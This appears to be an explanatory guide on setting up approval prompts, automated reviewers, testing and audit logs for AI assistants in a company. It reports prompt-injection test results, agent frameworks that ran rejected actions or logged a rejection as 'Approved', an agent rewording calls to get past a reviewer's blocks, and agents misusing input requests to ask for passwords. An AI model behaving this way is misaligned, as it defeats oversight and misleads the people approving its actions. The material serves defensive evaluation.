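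The comparison wasn't randomised, since users picked their own mode. Anthropic also selected only flagged sessions, so both percentages depend on how often each mode is flagged. If its systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making the rate higher in auto mode. Blocked attempts might also cause flags. The auto mode group would then include many sessions in which the reviewer had prevented the harm, and that alone would make its percentage look low.

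A trial could assign the mode at random and then examine a sample of *all* sessions. Until someone runs one, the comparison gives reason to think that automated review does no worse than approval as programmers actually practise it, but it doesn't measure how much better automated review does.

### Evidence on prompt injection

For its August announcement, Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all approval switched off. Automated review had a clearer effect in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own reviewer. OpenAI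 has since released a new version of that reviewer, which may do better.

### The company's load after three remedies

In this scenario, the hypothetical company has allowed internal e-mail and grouped its record updates, and now sends the updates to an automated reviewer. People still approve payments and e-mail to outsiders. The table is based on the assumption that people catch 13.6% of harmful calls throughout and that the reviewer misses 17%.

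| Arrangement | Prompts a day | Hours a day | Harmful calls stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6,000 | 13.3 | 0.4 |
| Internal e-mail allowed | 3,600 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| Record updates also grouped | 1,800 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Record updates reviewed by software instead | 1,600 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Each employee now answers four prompts a day instead of 15, and about one prompt in 900, instead of one in 2,000, concerns a harmful call. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 2,000 updates, there are eight false alarms a day. The assistant may get around most of them by rewording the call or asking.

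The improvement in the last column depends on error rates from coding. If the reviewer missed 81% of harmful record updates, the company would stop about 0.4 harmful calls a day, as it did at the start, but in a quarter of the time. The result is less favourable if staff are attentive. If they catch 60% of harmful calls, close to the rate for Yan's participants who approved every action, the original arrangement stops 1.8 a day. The final arrangement stops 1.9 if the reviewer misses 17%, but only 1.3 if it misses 81%. A company should find out how well its own staff judge a kind of call before it stops asking them to approve it.

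### What business customers have now

The new default that Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 applies to new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an e-mail before the change reached their organisations. In late November, new Cowork tasks on Enterprise plans still started with manual approval, except in Chrome's side panel, where they started in auto mode.

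From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. This applies to every plan, including Enterprise, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Administrators can set another default or turn auto mode off.

An Enterprise customer whose tasks start in manual mode isn't necessarily keeping people in charge of approvals. Anthropic lets employees switch Cowork to auto mode themselves unless an owner has removed the option. Switching changes the meaning of the permissions on each connector tool:

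| Tool's permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless the reviewer flags the call | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

If the hypothetical company has set "issue payment" to "Needs approval", an employee in auto mode may still be able to make a payment without seeing a prompt. "Always allow" exempts most tools from the automated review. In Claude Code, by contrast, if a user has written a rule that it must ask about a certain command, it still asks in auto mode.

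"Always ask" would solve the problem for payments, but Anthropic is still rolling it out, and an employee can cancel it by later clicking "Always allow" for the tool. It also covers only one tool, so the assistant might do the same thing with another. An administrator who wants prompts that employees can't remove should turn off auto mode for the organisation, then try a payment to a test supplier in every remaining mode. Cowork's company-wide rule that employees approve write tools for each task may also keep the prompt in place, and the same test would show whether it does.

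ChatGPT's nearest equivalent is "Allow low-risk actions". This level could still produce prompts for all three of the company's "ask" tools, because OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include nearly every kind of write. It could also let some of them run without a prompt, because whether ChatGPT prompts depends each time on the app, the permissions and the workspace's policies. An employee may be able to choose this level from an approval card. Doing so approves the current action and lets later low-risk actions through the same account run without prompts, unless a workspace policy overrides the choice.

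When a tool call is risky, Claude first looks for another way to finish the task and asks the user if it can't find one, while ChatGPT asks or refuses. Anthropic has published error rates for its reviewer, though they come from coding. OpenAI's help page gives none for how ChatGPT sorts calls, so customers have less evidence of its accuracy.

### Which prompts to keep

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on its reviewer. It tells Cowork users to watch closely, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. It also says that someone who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off with the reviewer.

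The reviewer is better at recognising a dangerous action than at deciding whether the user has consented to it. When a prompt asks Dana to approve an e-mail to an outsider, the company therefore learns something it can't find out elsewhere, such as which buyer she meant. It gains no such information by asking her whether a routine search is safe.

Making the reviewer more cautious with important systems is a poor substitute. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode wrongly blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk settings, where it still missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions. They suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of refusing more of them.

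Human approval adds little if the prompt is one of hundreds, or if the approver has nothing to check the call against. Payments avoid both problems because Finance handles 100 a day and Lena can compare each with its invoice. The median approval time was 33 seconds on the slower, more detailed screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that rate, reviewing the payments takes 55 minutes a day. If one payment in 500 is harmful and Finance catches 60% of those, it stops one about every eight working days, which takes less than eight hours of review.

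The company would do best to have software check each payment and a person approve those that pass. Claude's "Always ask" setting can't provide both checks, because the employee's answer replaces the automated review. The company would have to put one of them in the accounting system.

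## Testing, logging and reviewing the configuration

Vendors' documentation sometimes contradicts itself, and a limit that works in the browser may not apply elsewhere. The hypothetical company therefore has to test its settings before relying on them, and again after every important change.

### A test procedure

A tester tries three calls for each group in each place its members can use the assistant: one that should run without approval, one that should trigger an approval prompt, and one that the software should block.

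1. Set up a test account in each group, a dummy customer record, an outside mailbox that the company controls, and a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the company.
2. Write down the expected result of each call. In Claude, "View effective role" lists an employee's connector permissions and the role that grants each one. It is available only for members whose account role is "Custom", and it shows what the settings should produce, so it doesn't replace the test.
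3. Make the calls in a new conversation, since an old one may still contain a file that the assistant read before the administrator restricted it.
4. Make the "ask" call twice, rejecting it once and allowing it once.
5. Look up the result in the connected service instead of relying on the assistant's account of what it did.

With four groups and three places (browser, phone and shared agent), this comes to 48 calls. The tester should repeat a few of them with real employees' accounts, which often have roles that a fresh test account lacks.

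The test of a blocked call is the easiest to misjudge. If the tester asks for a payment and the assistant says it can't make one, that shows only that the model didn't try. If the product has an MCP server, the tester should also send the call from a separate program, using the tool's exact name, and check the accounting system's log to see whether it arrived.

These are some of the company's tests, using its default modes:

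| Account | Where and when | Call | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Browser | Search for a test document | Runs without a prompt |
| Sales | Browser | E-mail the outside mailbox | Asks, and the message arrives only after approval |
| Sales | Browser | Pay the test supplier €1 | No prompt and no payment |
| Sales | Phone | The same three calls | The same results |
| Sales | Omar's shared agent | Pay the test supplier €1 | No payment |
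| Finance | Browser | Pay the test supplier €1 | Asks Lena, not the person who made the request |
| Moved from Finance to Sales | Browser, once the change should have taken effect | Pay the test supplier €1 | No payment |
| Finance | Browser, while the permission service is unavailable | Search for a document, then pay €1 | No payment, and perhaps no search |

A shared agent needs its own test because, in products such as Glean, a tool's audience doesn't limit who can use the tool through an agent. A company that runs Cowork on a third-party platform has to test that deployment separately because Anthropic's connector permissions don't apply there.

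OpenAI advises asking a member to test any change to content restrictions by trying one permitted and one restricted item in new requests. This test is useful because similar settings in ChatGPT can have opposite effects. An empty list of allowed Google shared drives blocks every shared drive, but clearing the team lists for Microsoft Teams removes the restrictions those lists imposed. An empty list of allowed e-mail domains lets members connect accounts from any domain.

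### When the permission service fails

A control *fails closed* if an error removes access, and *fails open* if an error leaves access in place. Anthropic says Claude's connector permissions fail closed, and the employee gets a button to retry loading them. According to GitLab, an agent gets no tools if the service that determines the rules keeps failing, although GitLab's fix for local sessions has a known case in which it fails open.

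Failing closed makes the assistant less available. During an hour-long outage, the hypothetical company's 400 employees might be unable even to search files, which normally needs no approval. A product could reduce this disruption by using the last known settings for a few minutes, but someone who had just lost access would then keep it for that long. This makes more sense for searches than for payments. The company should also plan how Finance will pay urgent invoices by hand, so that nobody is tempted to set up an emergency account that bypasses the permissions and then stays in use.

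A customer can test how a gateway it runs itself behaves when it can't reach the permission service, by cutting a test copy's connection to that service. It can't switch off a vendor's servers, such as Anthropic's, so for a hosted product it has to ask the vendor for test results, including what happens to tools set to "ask".

### Whether "Approve" and "Reject" do what they should

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow people's approval decisions. An agent must not carry out a rejected action, and it must finish an approved one as long as the action is still possible and its conditions still hold. Both requirements need testing, because an agent that did nothing would always meet the first.

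In their November 2026 study, Deng and colleagues looked for failures in the model, the software that pauses and resumes the agent, and the workflow that connects the answer to an action. They ran the same situation with an approval and with a rejection, and checked the resulting records instead of asking a model to judge the outcome.

The model tests used 100 situations in a simulated online shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Three models each went through all 100 twice. None carried out a rejected action, but 7 of the 300 approved runs were left unfinished. In one, the agent made the first of two approved changes and then asked again about the second. In another, it asked again because the price had changed, which may have been right. Of 3,300 further runs with approvals, 68 (about 2%) were left unfinished.

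The software around the model caused larger losses. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, half of the approved actions (336 of 672) never ran after certain pauses, although the software had recorded the approvals. All 672 rejections worked. Fixing the scheduling code made every approved action run. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in one reply, but none when they arrived separately.

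Agno, another framework, acted on outdated approvals. In four cases, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up part of the reserve. The transfer still ran in all four cases with each model. When the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, the old transfer ran before the agent had read the new message.

Deng and colleagues also tested public workflows for n8n, an automation program. They tried 100 and could compare the results of approval and rejection in 59. Four of the 59 (6.8%, 95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%) carried out the action after a rejection. One sent a customer reply, one queued a video and one published a social media post, all without checking the answer. The fourth followed its rejection path but recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an assessor who checked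 only for that step would have passed them.

The researchers chose situations likely to expose faults, so their percentages don't show how common such failures are in companies. They also tested developers' frameworks and public workflows, not finished assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT. But the test is easy to repeat. The company's tester can approve two e-mails together and check that both arrive, reject a third and check that it doesn't, and pay an invoice by hand while its payment request is still awaiting approval.

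### What the log must hold

Suppose a customer complains about a payment three months later. To find out what happened, the company needs a record of the whole decision.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Requester | Omar, Finance |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 7 |
| Credentials | The agent's own service account |
| Tool and arguments | Issue payment: Norwood Packaging, €4,200, invoice number |
| Rule applied | Finance role and organisation limit, both on "ask" that day |
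| What the approver saw | A saved copy of the request |
| Answer | Lena allowed it |
| Times | Proposed 14:03, shown 14:10, answered and run 14:11 |
| Result | The accounting system's payment reference |

The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, points out that if an agent signs in with a person's credentials, an investigator can't tell its actions from that person's. Giving the agent its own identity solves only part of the problem. TechInformed reports a warning from government security agencies that the log of a confused deputy attack may look legitimate because it shows the trusted agent's identity. The company therefore needs to log the requester's name as well. Kotz, summarising two industry coalitions' comments to NIST, calls for a clear distinction between what the person intended and what the agent did. Logging the employee's original instruction next to the tool call would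 help reviewers compare the two.

The log should include what the approver saw, because the screen may have shown less than the tool call contained. GitLab's approval card, for example, shows the tool's name, a description of the action and two buttons.

The log must also include calls that people rejected or the software blocked. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Since the log will contain whole e-mails and bank details, the company should restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

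Products may not record all of this. OpenAI's Compliance Platform is available only to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Its coverage differs between apps, and OpenAI tells customers to confirm what the platform exports for each one before relying on the logs. The simplest check is to take one of the 48 test calls and try to fill in the table from the log.

### Useful measures

The log can supply several measures that are more informative than the approval rate.

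| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the request | Lena may have had the invoice open already |
| Rejections by tool | A tool whose calls are often wrong | A tool without rejections may be reliable, or nobody may be reading its prompts |
| Expired requests | An approver who is away or gets no notification | Some employees no longer need what they asked for |
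| Unused tools | Tools that the company could remove | Some jobs come up only once a year |

To measure how many harmful calls people catch, a company can plant test requests. These look like ordinary approval prompts but have no tool call behind them, so approving one does nothing. The approval software records the answer, tells the person it was a test and sends nothing to the agent. The company usually needs its own approval gateway for this, because it can't insert prompts into another company's product.

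The planted errors should be visible on the screen and resemble real ones, such as an e-mail to the wrong buyer or a payment that doesn't match its invoice. The company should also count rejections of ordinary requests.

Small tests give imprecise answers. If employees catch 14 of 100 planted requests, the catch rate is 14%, but a different 100 could easily have given another result. The Wilson method, which Deng and colleagues also use, calculates a 95% interval from the observed rate *p*, the number of requests *n*, and *z* = 1.96:

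**limits = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

With *p* = 0.14 and *n* = 100, the midpoint is 15.3% and the margin is 6.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 8.5% to 22.1%. If the company redesigned its prompts and employees then caught 22 of another 100, the improvement could still be due to chance.

One planted request per employee per quarter would give 400 results. At the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 11% to 18%. Sending all 400 to ten people would be less informative, because the result would depend heavily on those ten. If each employee sees four prompts a day, one planted request a quarter is about one prompt in 250, already more than three times the rate of harmful calls in the earlier scenario. Planting many more could make people unusually watchful and inflate the measured catch rate.

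### Telling staff about the tests

The company should tell employees that it plants test requests, and why, but not when. Secret tests can damage trust once someone discovers them, and in some countries an employer has to inform or consult staff representatives before monitoring employees. The announcement may make everyone more careful for a while, which would be welcome but might make the first results better than later ones.

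Results are best reported by department and tool, without naming individuals. If a missed test counts against Dana, her safest course is to reject anything slightly unusual, which will delay her colleagues' work. A low catch rate may also result from a prompt that hides the recipient. The security team needs to know about the tests in advance, because an employee who spots a planted fraud may report it as a real one.

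### Reviewing access

Some events should trigger a review without waiting for the next scheduled one.

When someone changes jobs or leaves, the administrator removes them from their old group, checks their rights in the connected services and retries a call that should be blocked. If the person is leaving, the administrator also has to find the agents they built, the accounts connected to those agents and any scheduled tasks. Omar's refund agent may keep issuing refunds after he has gone. In a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies could also use SCIM, which already carries changes in staff accounts between systems, to create and revoke agents' identities.

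When a connector adds tools, someone has to sort each one, choose its groups and test it. In ChatGPT's review of Microsoft permissions, OpenAI marks some actions as "Upcoming", so an administrator may be granting rights for actions that aren't available yet. Changing the policy on future actions doesn't withdraw consent that the company has already given to the connected service. Claude roles can also grant built-in features in advance, because a role set to "All capabilities" receives each new feature as Anthropic launches it. A role set to "Only selected" doesn't change.

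Employees will also report tools that have stopped working, often without knowing which setting is responsible. In Claude, the administrator can compare "View effective role" with the company-wide rule for the tool. For ChatGPT, OpenAI recommends checking the member's access to the app, then the enabled actions and approval level, then the connected account and its rights, and finally the content restrictions. It also warns against broadening permissions in the connected service just to make a control available. If the same complaint recurs, the tool probably belongs to another group as well.

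### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires "high-risk" AI systems to let people oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias);
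- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and an approval step alone wouldn't satisfy it, because someone must also be able to stop the system safely. For example, stopping an assistant after it has changed a delivery address but before it has notified the warehouse could leave conflicting records.

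Most of the hypothetical company's uses, such as searching files and sending e-mail, are unlikely to count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can qualify, including recruitment, decisions about promotion or dismissal, and judging whether a person is creditworthy. An assistant that ranks job applicants, or one that scores employees on how they answer approval prompts, could fall under Article 14. The Act exempts some narrow preparatory tasks, so borderline uses need legal advice. A company that repurposes a general assistant for a high-risk use may also take on the provider's legal duties.

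artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the current start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but Dana can know about it and still approve an e-mail to the wrong buyer. Results from planted requests would be better evidence of effective oversight than a certificate of course attendance.

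### Current NIST guidance

NIST's most direct guidance on agents is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) and three colleagues published on 27 October. It sets out ten principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. According to that summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle. A practical guide with worked examples is still to come.

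In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approval requests are meant to provide. It also noted that an agent can misuse MCP's requests for more input to ask an employee for a password. The company should tell its staff never to enter passwords in these requests.

NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also completed NIST IR 8587, their guidance on tokens, in September. It is written for federal agencies and their cloud providers, but other companies can use it. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the guidance covers how long tokens last and how to revoke them, and recommends monitoring changes to permissions. It makes customers responsible for reviewing permissions and configuring the services they use, even when the provider runs the infrastructure.

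Assessors who use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, don't yet have a version adapted to agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned versions for single agents and groups of agents, but so far NIST has released only an outline for predictive AI. The project changed its name in October 2026, when US agencies had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a search for the newest NIST documents should include both terms.
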